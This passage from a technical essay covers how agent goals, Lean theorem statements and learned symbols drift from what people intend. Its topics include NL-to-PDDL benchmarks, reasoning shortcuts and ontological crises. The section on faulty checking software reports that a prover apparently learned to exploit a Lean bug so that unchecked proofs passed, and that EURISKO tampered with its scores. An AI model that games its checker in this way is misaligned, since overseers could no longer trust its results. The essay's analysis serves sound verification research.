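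A list of authorised changes would therefore not stop the agent from deleting the paper without archiving it. A user who wants the paper archived and then deleted has to authorise both actions, so an agent that only deletes it stays within the list. The list lacks the condition that the paper may be deleted only if a copy exists.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks for something close to that condition in language-model agents. Before a tool call runs, the program uses a hand-written description of the tools to look for a sequence of calls that would undo that call. If it finds none, or only one that scores below a threshold, it blocks the call. A shield also blocks actions in advance, but it tests them against a formal safety condition. With suitable entries for the disk domain, `delete(paper)` would fail this test before archiving and pass it afterwards,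 without anybody listing harms or later goals. However, the check can also block useful actions, because many of them cannot be undone. Across six models and three customer-service domains, the average task score rose in only 8 of 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest got worse. Most models got worse on retail tasks. The scores measure completed tasks, so they show how the check affects usefulness more clearly than how much harm it prevents.

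## Turning instructions into formal goals

Most people who use a planner type instructions in ordinary sentences rather than writing fluents or `dont-disturb` constraints. In many hybrid agents, a language model translates these instructions into a formal language, which for planning is usually PDDL. PDDL splits a task into two files. The domain file describes the actions, and the problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Usually an engineer has already written the domain file, so the language model writes only the problem file. A parser then checks the grammar, a planner searches for a plan, and a validator replays the plan to confirm that it reaches the goal.

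None of these three programs sees the user's sentence, so all of them can do their jobs perfectly on the wrong goal.

Suppose someone types: "Get disk use below 90%, and make sure there's a copy of the paper on tape." The correct goal for the disk domain is

```
(:goal (and (low_use) (on_tape paper)))
```

and the shortest plan archives `paper` and then deletes it. The table shows what follows from this translation and from three wrong ones.

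| Goal the model writes | Planner's answer | What the user gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `low_use` and `on_tape(paper)` | archive, then delete | what they asked for |
| `low_use` | delete | the only copy is gone |
| `on_tape(paper)` | archive | the disk is still full |
| `low_use` and `on_disk(paper)` | no plan exists | an error message |

All four goals are grammatical, and three of them have valid plans. The last has none because disk use in this domain is never low while `paper` is on the disk, so the planner exposes only that mistake. In the second row, the user asked for a copy, but the model left that half of the request out of the goal, and the planner destroys the paper. The same damage occurs when a user forgets to ask for a copy.

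### How often models get the goal right

There are many correct ways to write one goal, so measuring accuracy requires a test of whether two problem files mean the same thing. Zuo, Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Planetarium*, built one. They call two problems equivalent if some one-to-one renaming f of the fluents turns the first problem into the second:

- f(I₁) = I₂, so the initial states match.
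- f turns the actions A₁ into the actions A₂.
- f turns the set of states that satisfy G₁ into the set of states that satisfy G₂.

The last condition compares states rather than formulas. If there are only two blocks, D and E, then D can be on E only when E is on the table, D has nothing on top of it and the robot's hand is empty, so a goal that lists all these facts is equivalent to the goal "D is on E". The algorithm first adds to each goal every fact that holds in all its reachable goal states. It then represents each problem as a graph, with nodes for objects and facts and edges from each fact to the objects it mentions. Finally, it tests whether the two graphs match. Zuo and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns "equivalent" exactly when the definition holds. In the disk domain, the first two goals in the table fail the test, because `low_use` alone is also satisfied in the state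 where no copy exists.

The benchmark contains 145,918 pairs of descriptions and problem files from three small domains: Blocks World, where a robot hand stacks blocks; Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms; and Floor Tile, where robots paint tiles. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a plan, but only 24.8% were correct. Checking only whether a planner could find a plan would therefore have accepted nearly four times as many files as were correct.

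The 24.8% average combines 65.5% in Blocks World, 8.8% in Floor Tile and 0% in Gripper. In many of the errors, the models added object types even though the domain file in the prompt had none, perhaps because published versions of Gripper often have them. These are notation errors, so the low average somewhat exaggerates how often GPT-4o misunderstood the text's instructions.

Newer models have nearly solved these problems. In 2026, Rosa, Santos and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on samples of about 60 Planetarium problems, with up to three attempts at each (*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*). Between 93% and 100% of the final files were equivalent to the reference.

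Having the model build the problem through tool calls, instead of writing the whole file at once, removes most of the remaining errors. In Saraiva and Kirste's 2026 workshop paper, *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, each call declared an object, an initial fact or a goal. A planning library stored the problem and rejected any declaration that did not fit the domain, such as a fact about an object that did not exist yet. On 2,550 problems from Blocks World, Logistics and Rovers, accuracy was between 98% and 100% in every domain. Qwen 3.5 got 6 problems wrong and GPT-OSS got 15. When the same models wrote the whole file at once, their error rates were 7.1% and 5.5%, so the tool calls added only the last few percentage points of accuracy. Asking the model to review its work before solving helped little, correcting a wrong formalisation in only 2.7%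 of runs.

### What the easy domains leave out

Saraiva and Kirste generated their descriptions from templates, which, unlike real users, name every block and every relation in nearly the order the file needs them. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2025) had models write both files from descriptions that varied in naturalness. Accuracy fell as the descriptions became more natural, partly because they left common-sense facts unstated. A person who reads that a block is on top of a stack knows that nothing is on it, but the models often left out the fact `clear`, which must hold before a robot can pick the block up. This omission made the problem unsolvable or led to a wrong plan. Those models are now old, and current ones may well do better, but the near-perfect results of 2026 come from text that avoids this difficulty.

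Ambiguous requests are harder to test. If someone types "clear some space, but don't lose anything important", there is no single correct problem file to compare the output with. A benchmark that scores against a reference can only include requests whose meaning someone has already settled.

Problems involving numbers and time are also hard to formalise. On six sets of problems with durations, quantities or something to minimise, such as fuel, Rosa and colleagues' pipeline accepted between 93% and 100% of the files from the two stronger models, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. The comparison was strict, so many of the other files may have been acceptable. Still, the faults Rosa and colleagues describe include missing starting quantities and a missing line stating what to minimise. Without that line, a planner does not look for plans that save fuel.

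Most of these tests also assume a correct domain file. In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues asked nine models, the newest from 2025, to write the actions for 24 new domains. They compared a model's domain with the intended one by generating up to 100 plans per problem in each and checking whether those plans were valid in the other. The models usually produced files that ran, but the best result was 5 equivalent domains out of 16. In the hardest eight domains, which they tested in a simpler way, the most common fault was a missing precondition, which allowed an action when it should have been ruled out.

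Such a fault could cause harm even when the goal is correct. Suppose that `archive(f)` needs a blank tape in the drive, but the model left out that precondition. The planner still returns archive-then-delete. If the drive is empty and nothing checks whether the archiving worked, the agent then deletes the only copy. Tantakoun and colleagues also found that models had more trouble spotting missing conditions than superfluous ones. When asked whether an action contained a specific kind of error, the models were right 70.5% of the time about missing conditions and 83% about superfluous ones.

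### Theorems that do not state the intended problem

Mathematicians who use AI provers face the same translation problem. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A person, or often a language model, translates a problem into a Lean statement. A prover then looks for a proof, and Lean's kernel checks it.

The kernel is a small program that checks every step of the finished proof against the rules of logic. If it works correctly, it rules out gaps, invented lemmas and persuasive but invalid arguments, however unreliable the prover is. This is an advantage over having more models review the proof. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes a paper that had passed several independent AI reviews. When GPT-5.6-Sol began to formalise it in Lean, gaps appeared in two of the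 arguments by the next day, and the model repaired both.

The kernel has no access to the original problem, so it can't check whether the formal statement matches it. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems and found many ways a statement can differ from the problem it is meant to express. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing 2 by 0 also gives 0, so a formula copied exactly from a textbook can change its meaning. One statement in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, had contradictory assumptions that Lean could easily refute. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics.

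The best-known case outside benchmarks is Problem 124 in an online catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős. In 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version that Boris Alexeev had given it. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, this version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the Google DeepMind collection that contains the statement, gives a milder account, in which the statement included an unintended extra hypothesis but Aristotle's proof did not rely on it. The two accounts may concern different defects. A proof that doesn't use an extra hypothesis also proves the statement without it, but that statement can still be easier than the question Erdős had in mind.

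Problem 728 was vague, so people had to decide which reading counted. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle of one reading, without knowing whether it was the intended one. Participants in the catalogue's forum then agreed on what the problem meant. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to that version, which led to a full solution.

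A faulty formal statement can be as hard to prove as the intended one, or even impossible. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven were different problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended. The project has fixed 291 such errors in total.

So people still have to read the statement and any nonstandard definitions it uses. This is far less work than reading the proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports formalisations of recent results on Erdős problems that are about 4,000 to 14,600 lines long, while a theorem's statement often takes only a few lines. It also helps if other people have examined the statement before the prover starts. When OpenAI announced its proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time, the Lean proof used the statement already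 in *Formal Conjectures*, changing only things like imports and notation.

### Faults in the checking software

A proof can also pass because the software around the kernel is faulty. Lean's `apply?` command helps people writing proofs by searching the library for a useful lemma, and a proof that still contains it is incomplete. In versions before 4.20.0, a bug could suppress the usual warning, so Lean appeared to accept a theorem that the kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. *LeanTree* (2025) identifies two incorrect ones, for problems from the 2005 and 2007 Putnam competitions for university students.

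Reinforcement learning rewarded DeepSeek's prover for whatever the checking software accepted. *LeanTree* suggests that the smaller version of the model may have learned to exploit `apply?`, which would help explain why it beat a version almost a hundred times larger on some problems. EURISKO, an older program, exploited its own evaluation by tampering with its scores.

The kernel has had bugs too, including two that came to light in July 2026. One, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get any theorem accepted. According to Lean (2026), such a program already had cruder ways to cheat, and the bug did not affect comparator, the separate tool recommended for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

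The other bug also got past comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof, produced with AI assistance, exploited a flaw in the kernel. According to a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the flaw was fixed one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported it on 28 July. Adding a second, independently written checker protects well against accidental errors, but less well against someone who attacks both checkers, as Kumar did. Lean confirms that one such checker, nanoda, did not contain the kernel's flaw. It still accepted the false proof, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts, because Kumar had also exploited a separate bug in nanoda.

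In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a tiny bogus proof of the theorem, which Lean displayed as correct. The fault was in a string-splitting function outside the kernel.

These 2026 cases came from people looking for bugs or demonstrating them. The DeepSeek case is the more worrying precedent for agents trained against a checker, because nobody had set out to attack Lean. Wrong statements are still the larger problem, because a proof of the wrong statement will pass even after developers fix the checker and rerun every old proof.

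### Checking the translation

The simplest check is to translate the formal goal back into ordinary language. The goal that destroys the paper translates back to "disk use is below 90%", and the user can see that this omits the tape copy. The translator should not see the original request, or they may fill in the missing half from it. The check misses errors that read correctly in English. For example, "n minus m" reads the same whether or not Lean turns negative results into zero.

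Translating a formal proof back into prose can also show what the prover did. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) started from a proof that ChatGPT drafted and the prover Aristotle formalised. The mathematicians noticed a gap in the draft only afterwards and could not see how the formal proof had passed. When they translated it back into prose, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked.

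A language model can compare the request with the formula, but the results so far are poor. On 92 problems for which Ammanamanchi and colleagues had labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. That is good enough to select which statements a person should review. In Rosa and colleagues' pipeline, a critic had to approve each file. They checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. In the other 11, the critic had accepted 3 unfaithful files and rejected 8 faithful ones. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini as the critic, so a stronger model would probably do better.

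A goal can be tested on examples, much like ordinary software. The tester lists a few final states that the goal should accept and a few it should reject. The goal `low_use` should reject a state with low disk use and no copy of the paper, but it accepts it. More than a third of the entries in *Formal Conjectures* are small supporting statements that check whether a definition behaves as expected in easy cases. The project also has DeepMind's prover AlphaProof try to prove and disprove its statements. When an attempt succeeds, it is usually because the statement contains a mistake, so a surprisingly easy proof of a hard problem is a warning sign. Examples catch errors only in the cases somebody thought to try, and provers find only errors that make a statement easy to prove or refute.

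Several models can also translate the same request independently. If their goals are not equivalent, at least one is wrong or the request is ambiguous. This catches random errors but misses those the models share, such as the unwanted object types that different models kept adding in *Planetarium*. Comparing the goals can also be difficult. Planetarium's exact test needs code written for each domain, and Tantakoun and colleagues' exchange of plans can miss a difference that none of the sampled plans reveals.

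If the request is ambiguous, someone has to ask the user. A good question describes a concrete situation that satisfies one candidate goal but not another, such as "Would it be all right if the disk had space but the paper was not on tape?" The user can answer that without reading PDDL. Sometimes clarifying a request changes it. Attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978 showed that it needed several extra conditions, and its catalogue entry now includes them. But users can only settle questions that someone thinks to ask, and they will stop reading carefully if an agent asks about everything. Rosa and colleagues leave this kind of dialogue to future work, since their system receives the whole description at once.

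Assisted rule synthesis starts with goals too broad to translate directly into logic. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) proposes a pipeline for goals such as "respond correctly to a sudden obstacle on the road". A language model breaks the goal into conditions that would achieve it, such as emergency braking, merges overlapping ones, and translates the remaining conditions into logic. It also assesses which conditions are necessary and which combinations are sufficient. A second stage is designed to use an automated solver to check the rules for correct syntax, contradictions with existing rules and violations of stated safety properties.

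The solver can catch a rule that contradicts another or uses a term the system doesn't have. It can't detect a condition that the language model never proposed, and the model itself decides whether the set of conditions is sufficient. Rehan and colleagues tried the approach as a proof of concept in two driving scenarios. In one of their examples, the model merges "driver maintains control of the vehicle" with "driver is aware of surrounding traffic", although a driver can do one without the other. The combined rule still requires both, but the pipeline can no longer test whether each is necessary.

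## Making the symbols mean what their names say

Suppose the formal goal is correct and requires `low_use` and `on_tape(paper)`. The agent still needs a way to find out whether `on_tape(paper)` is true. On a computer, it can query the operating system. A robot or a car must rely on sensors, usually through a neural network, and its planner treats the network's output as true. Grounding is the link between a symbol such as `pedestrian` and the things in the world it is supposed to stand for.

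Marra and colleagues count giving symbols their intended meanings as one of the two major challenges for neurosymbolic AI, along with the amount of computation required. A symbol's meaning in the network has to be compatible with the meaning intended by the person who wrote the specification, and a matching format does not ensure that it is. For example, a network meant to compute the probability that two independent events both occur should output 0.14 when their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2. A designer can force the output to lie between 0 and 1, but the network may still output a different number in that range.

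### Learning symbols from answers alone

The direct way to teach a network its symbols is to label them, for instance by marking every pedestrian and red light in thousands of dashcam images. This is expensive, so developers usually supply only the final answers, such as whether the car should stop. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review how this works. For an input x, the network gives a probability p(c | x) to each combination c of symbol values. If the rules derive exactly one answer from each combination, the probability of an answer y is

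p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c from which the rules derive y.

Training adjusts the network to make the correct answers as probable as possible.

Suppose x is a pair of images, a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3, and the only label is their sum, 5. If digits run from 0 to 4, four pairs sum to 5: (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). Training raises their total probability, which reaches 1 whether the network is certain of the correct pair, (2, 3), or of a wrong one, such as (4, 1). According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), standard training has no mechanism for escaping such a wrong solution. Its example is a network that reads every pair summing to 10 as (8, 2), and so gets the sum right without learning to read digits.

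Weaker supervision allows even cruder solutions. Marra and colleagues describe a task with three images in which the network is trained only on the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by labeling every image 0.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over symbols that achieves the highest possible likelihood on the training data but does not match the true distribution. The definition is simpler for a network that is always certain of its symbols. Let g be the true symbol values, α(g) the values the network reports, β(c) the answer that the rules derive from c, and S the set of true combinations that occur in training. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the intended mapping, α(g) = g, and

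β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in S.

The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings that meet this condition, minus one for the intended mapping. It depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the mappings the network's architecture can express, and anything else the training objective rewards or penalises.

### Four sums and three mappings

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A network reads images of the digits 0 to 4 one at a time, and its training data contains only four sums: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6.

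The sums 0+0 and 0+1 force the network to read 0 as 0 and 1 as 1. If it reads a 2 as some number t, it has to read a 3 as 5 − t and a 4 as 6 − t. No reading can exceed 4, so t must be 2, 3 or 4.

| Value of t | Reads 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 as | Answer to the new sum 3+4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (intended) | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 3, 2, 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 4, 1, 2 | 3 |

All three mappings get every training sum right. They also pass a test on new handwriting if the test uses the same four pairs. Only a new pair such as 3+4 reveals the difference.

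Any one of three small changes removes the ambiguity. A fifth training sum, 2+2=4, forces t to be 2, and so does a label on a single image of a 2. Requiring the network to read different digits as different numbers also works, because it rules out t = 3, where the network reads both 2 and 4 as 3, and t = 4, where it reads both 1 and 3 as 1.

More training data does not always teach a network to use symbols as their names suggest. Suppose a car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still makes the correct decision in every situation. The mistake would not show up in the decisions even if the training data contained every combination of pedestrians and lights, because the rule treats the two symbols alike.

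Marconato, Vergari and colleagues then imagine reusing this network in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. A pedestrian steps into the road, the network classifies the pedestrian as a red light, and the ambulance drives on. The rules are correct and the engine applies them correctly. A proof that the ambulance always stops when `pedestrian` is true would also be correct, and a shield relying on the same network would not intervene.

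A shortcut does not harm the car's decisions as long as the rules and the traffic stay the same. But if someone changes a rule without retraining the network, the hidden error in a learned symbol can cause an accident. MYCIN's rules were also easy to change, but physicians supplied its facts, so a new rule could not expose a badly learned symbol.

### How often networks take shortcuts

A task may allow shortcuts that training never finds, so Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested three ways of combining networks with rules to see what happens in practice. DeepProbLog computes the probability of each answer with the sum given above, the Semantic Loss penalises a network for outputs that break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks give formulas degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

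In one task, the networks learned to add two handwritten digits from data that covered every possible pair. The researchers collected 30 networks of each type that performed near-optimally on the sums and checked how each network classified the digits. Shortcuts affected 96.7% of the DeepProbLog networks, 82.9% of those trained with the Semantic Loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks. In a second task, finding the parity of three bits, shortcuts affected every network.

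These networks processed all their inputs together. When the researchers made them process each digit or bit separately, the rate fell to 0% in both tasks. A network that processes one image at a time can't adjust its reading of one digit to fit the other. But this doesn't work for every rule. If the rule is the parity of two bits, a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still get all the answers right. Separate processing is also hard to arrange for a street scene, where software must first find the objects and may make mistakes.

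Shortcuts return when the training data has gaps. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, training covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Every network processed the digits separately, but it could still swap odd and even digits and keep the sums correct. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100, was between 85 and 99 for the sums but below 1 for the digits. The table shows how the digit scores changed with three remedies.

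| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and digit labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction requires the network to redraw each image from the digit it reported, which is difficult if it reads different digits as the same one. This would rule out both shortcuts in the four-sum example. But in MNIST-EvenOdd, Takemura and colleagues found a shortcut that gives every digit a different wrong value, and reconstruction can't rule it out. The entropy remedy rewards the network for using all the digits about equally often. Complete digit labels would leave only the intended mapping, so the labels in this experiment were presumably too few to work alone.

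Training on several tasks that share symbols was more effective. With three training pairs of digits, networks that learned only to add scored 0 on the digits, and networks that learned only to multiply scored between 38 and 78. Networks that learned both scored between 98 and 99.8. Multiplication can rule out wrong digit values that addition allows. In the four-sum example, 2×3=6 excludes t = 4, which would make the product 4×1=4, and 2×4=8 excludes t = 3, which would make it 3×3=9. The choice of second task matters, though, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues show that a shortcut can remain when a network learns both the sum of two digits and which one is larger.

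The results are weaker on real roads. BDD-OIA is a set of driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no symbols, such as whether the road is clear. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the driving decisions but only 39.4 on the symbols. Adding symbol labels raised the symbol score to 60.5 and lowered the decision score to 68.2. Some of the labels were wrong, especially for scenes where the car could turn left. The 2025 review lists four remedies researchers have tried on this dataset, including symbol labels, and none prevented all shortcuts.

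### When the rules settle the meanings

The definition of a shortcut refers only to the task, so developers can look for shortcuts before training. Several recent results concern identifiability, the condition that the rules and the training answers leave only one possible meaning for each symbol.

A 2025 theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues, explained in the review, gives two conditions under which every network that achieves the highest possible likelihood reports the intended symbols. First, the task must have no shortcuts among mappings that are always certain. Second, splitting probability between two readings with different answers must always make the system less confident in its answer. DeepProbLog meets the second condition. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, perfect training, and true symbols that fully determine the answers.

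Another result in the review, by Wang and colleagues, covers finite data. It applies when one network processes k inputs separately and k copies of one value always give a different answer from k copies of any other. Addition meets this condition because 0+0, 1+1, 2+2 and so on all have different sums. As the error rate on the answers approaches zero, the error rate on the symbols is at most proportional to the k-th root of the answer error rate. For two digits, a 1% error rate on the sums therefore guarantees only that the error rate on the digits is at most on the order of 10%. The result does not apply to the four-sum example, because its training data lacks the pairs 2+2, 3+3 and 4+4.

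Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a second mapping that fits the rules. If it finds none, the rules determine the symbols. The problem is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, but the program took less than a second on their benchmarks. Swapping two symbols at a time and checking whether any rule breaks is quicker, but it can miss shortcuts. Suppose three symbols take the values 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the symbol before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but shifting all three from 0, 1, 2 to 1, 2, 0 does not.

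The researchers ran the program on eight benchmarks. Even when they required a different symbol for every output, only two tasks had no shortcuts, and the shortcut count for both driving tasks reached the program's limit of 10,000. To remove the shortcuts from BDD-OIA, they had to fix the meanings of all 21 outputs, which amounts to labelling everything. The driving results come from a few synthetic examples, so the full training data may allow fewer shortcuts.

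The theory also helps predict where trained networks go wrong. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained networks on digit arithmetic and found 94 shortcuts. All of them occurred when the correct product was 0, the only answer the theory had identified as a problem, because if one digit is 0, the other can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the shortcuts moved with it. Under a different version of the theory, another twelve answers were ambiguous, but none of them led to a shortcut.

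Checks on grounding can also have formalisation errors. Xu found such a problem in applying Takemura and colleagues' account of symmetry to benchmarks whose symbols have different numbers of possible values. If a developer pads the shorter lists of values to equal length, the analysis can give 90.91% as the share of pairs of alternative solutions that symmetry fails to explain, in a task where the correct figure is 0%. The result also changes with the order of the attributes in a configuration file.

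### Reporting doubt about symbols

If developers can't remove a shortcut, they can try to make the network's confidence show which symbols the shortcut affects. Ordinary networks often assign high confidence even to badly grounded symbols. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, rewards them for reading the symbols differently while still getting the answers right, and averages their predictions. In the four-sum example, networks with the three different mappings would all give the same readings for images of 0 and 1. For an image of a 2, their average would give equal probability to 2, 3 and 4.

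A single network usually can't represent this kind of doubt, because most designs treat the symbols as independent once the input is known. Suppose t = 2 and t = 3 are equally plausible. For a 2 followed by a 3, the network should give half its probability to (2, 3) and half to (3, 2). If it treats the digits as independent, it gives a quarter to each of these pairs and a quarter each to (2, 2) and (3, 3), which have the wrong sums. Training penalises this, which pushes the network towards a single mapping, even if it is the wrong one. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids the problem with a single network that fills in the symbols in steps, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. In the experiments the review cites, it matched or improved on bears.

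People can use these estimates to decide where a label would be most useful. In a task with eight possible mappings, Takemura and colleagues needed only two well-chosen labels to find the intended mapping. An agent can also use the estimates to avoid irreversible actions that depend on a symbol whose meaning is uncertain. However, agreement between networks is weak evidence that a symbol has its intended meaning, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

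*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* proposes that users query a trained network in logic and correct it with further constraints, and predicts that this will reduce reasoning shortcuts. But some queries miss these shortcuts. If a network has swapped pedestrians and red lights, the answer to "does the car stop whenever `pedestrian` is true?" is still yes. Someone has to compare the symbol with the images to discover the swap.

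### Symbols from pretrained models

Vision-language models have already learned what many words refer to, so developers can get symbols from them instead of training a new network. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) describes a system that gives such a model a set of images and prompts it to list objects, properties and actions. For one set, the model outputs symbols such as `cake`, `candles` and `blow`. The system then searches for a rule that separates the images that fit a hidden concept from those that don't.

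Using a pretrained model should remove much of the ambiguity that comes from training on answers alone. The word "pedestrian" appears in many contexts where "red light" would be wrong, so a pretrained model is unlikely to swap the two just because one traffic rule treats them alike.

It also brings in the model's own errors. In *Concept-RuleNet*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out that vision-language models often hallucinate facts, especially about images unlike their training data. They also argue that symbols drawn only from a task's labels are too loosely connected to the images' content. Their system first collects visual concepts from a sample of the training images. Later, a separate vision component, which can also be wrong, estimates how strongly each symbol is present in a new image.

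Pretrained models can also produce labels for training a smaller network. The 2025 review warns that these labels may be very noisy, since pretrained models sometimes get even basic concepts wrong. Marra and colleagues similarly warn that networks that take their named concepts from pretrained models may inherit mismatched meanings along with useful knowledge.

Still, pretrained models seem to be an improvement. If a model misses one pedestrian in a hundred, a developer can measure that with a modest set of labelled images, and some of the errors will cause wrong decisions during testing. A shortcut, by contrast, leaves all the training decisions correct. But if developers fine-tune the pretrained model on driving decisions alone, they again reward correct decisions whatever the symbols mean, and shortcuts could return.

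A model that uses the words in a rule exactly as most people do may still not use them as the rule's writer intended. A traffic rule about pedestrians should presumably cover a child on a scooter and a person lying in the road, though neither is a typical pedestrian. Someone has to decide whether the rule covers such cases and test the model on them.

### Learning what actions do

When nobody has written a planner's domain model, a program can learn one from records of past actions. In 2017, Roni Stern and Brendan Juba proposed a cautious method that treats a fact as a precondition of an action if it was true every time the action succeeded. The method drops any other fact, because the action has succeeded without it.

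The table applies this to three recorded uses of `delete(paper)` in the disk domain, with an extra fluent for whether it was night.

| Record | Facts beforehand | Preconditions kept so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | on disk, on tape, night | on disk, on tape, night |
| 2 | on disk, on tape, day | on disk, on tape |
| 3 | on disk, not on tape, day | on disk |

After one record, the learned model allows deletion only at night and only if the paper is on tape. Neither condition is necessary, and the method uses later records to remove both. It never drops a true precondition, because the action could not have succeeded without it.

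It treats facts that were always false in the same way. Disk use was high before all three deletions, so the learned model also requires `low_use` to be false. Without such conditions, the agent might use an action in a new kind of situation, where the action could have an effect that isn't in the records. The method learns an action's effects by comparing the states before and after it.

Any plan that is valid in the learned model is therefore valid in the real domain and ends in the predicted state. However, the planner will sometimes fail to find a plan that exists, especially when it has few records. Stern and Juba showed that the number of records needed to make such failures rare grows manageably with the size of the domain. Language models that write action descriptions tend to make the opposite error of leaving out preconditions.

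This guarantee ensures that plans work as predicted, but not that they are harmless. After two records, a planner with the goal `low_use` has to archive the paper before deleting it, because the learned model requires a copy on tape. The third record, in which somebody deleted the paper without a backup, removes that requirement. The planner can now delete the only copy, and the model correctly predicts the result.

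More data therefore makes the model less cautious, and any protection the model gave against harm was accidental. A designer who wants to keep that protection should write it as a `dont-disturb` constraint, which no record can remove.

Besides the usual assumptions of classical planning, the guarantee requires that the records describe each state correctly. If a network supplies `on_tape(paper)` and has learned to output it whenever there is a tape in the drive, the method learns an accurate model of whether the drive holds a tape, rather than whether the paper is on tape. The constraint would fail as well, because it would protect any file the network labels as on tape.

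### When the agent's model of the world is replaced

Even a well-grounded symbol can lose its meaning if the agent later gets a better model of the world. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011. An ontology here is the set of states or objects an agent uses to describe its environment. If the agent replaces its ontology, a goal that refers to the old states or objects may no longer be well defined.

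Suppose the office in the disk example moves its files to an encrypted storage service. Instead of disks and tapes, the new model has fluents for whether the service holds a file's data and whether the user has the key needed to read it. The old constraint required each file to remain on disk or on tape. In the new model, this could mean that the data must remain, or that both the data and the key must remain. If the agent adopts the weaker reading, it may discard the key and leave the user with a paper that nobody can open.

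De Blanc proposes looking for a mapping between the states of the two models that makes the effects of actions as similar as possible, and using it to transfer the agent's utilities to the new model. This helps in the office example, where a user could always restore a file from tape under the old model but needs the key under the new one. The stronger reading therefore matches the old behavior better.

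But some things that people care about don't affect how actions work. The old tapes were in a locked cabinet, while the new service can store files privately or on a public page. Restoring works equally well from both, so the similarity of actions gives no reason to prefer private storage. The old model had no fluent for privacy, because nobody needed one when every tape was locked away. As in the four-sum example, several readings fit all the past cases and differ only in new ones.

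One advantage of an explicit goal is that if `on_tape` no longer exists in the new model, an ordinary planner rejects the old constraint as an error, and somebody has to rewrite it. The change is more dangerous if the developers keep the name `on_tape` but redefine it to mean "the service holds the data". The constraint still parses and the planner enforces it, but the agent is now allowed to throw away the key.

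## Giving the agent rules of conduct

A `dont-disturb` constraint rules out plans before the agent carries them out. It gives no guidance once a paper it was meant to protect is gone, perhaps because a colleague deleted it. People cover such cases with a second duty, which is to tell the paper's owner if they do lose it. They also give each other rules that sometimes conflict, and expect whoever follows them to know which matters more. Both these backup duties and these unstated priorities are hard to express in logic.

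### Obligation and permission in logic

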